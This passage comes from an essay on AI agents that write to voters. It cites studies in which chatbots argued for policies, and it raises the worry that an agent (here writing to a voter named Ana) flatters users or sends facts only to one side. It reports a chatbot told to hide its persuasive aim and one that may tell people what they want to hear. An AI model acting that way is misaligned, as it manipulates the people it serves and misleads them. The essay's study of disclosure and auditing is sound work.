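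Unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring people closer together. Their views became slightly more spread out, but this change was not clearly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. If Ana's agent told her what she wanted to hear, it would rarely find a reason to question her vote, and its silence would make her current and informed preferences appear to agree.

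### What the agent should disclose

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from persuasion. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, including which position it would argue for and that it should hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points.

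Ana should therefore be able to read her agent's instructions and see why it wrote to her. But people who discount a hidden campaign may discount good evidence too. The experiment measured how far people's views moved, and a smaller shift doesn't always mean better judgment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that such disclosures can mislead because they depend on what the company reports, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

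Users couldn't detect the problem with the 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents even if the agents' instructions were honest. Each supporter would get an accurate, well-sourced message but wouldn't see that the opponents had got none. The company could easily see this, and for each measure it could publish how many people on each side its agents wrote to, which facts they sent, and how many people then changed their vote.
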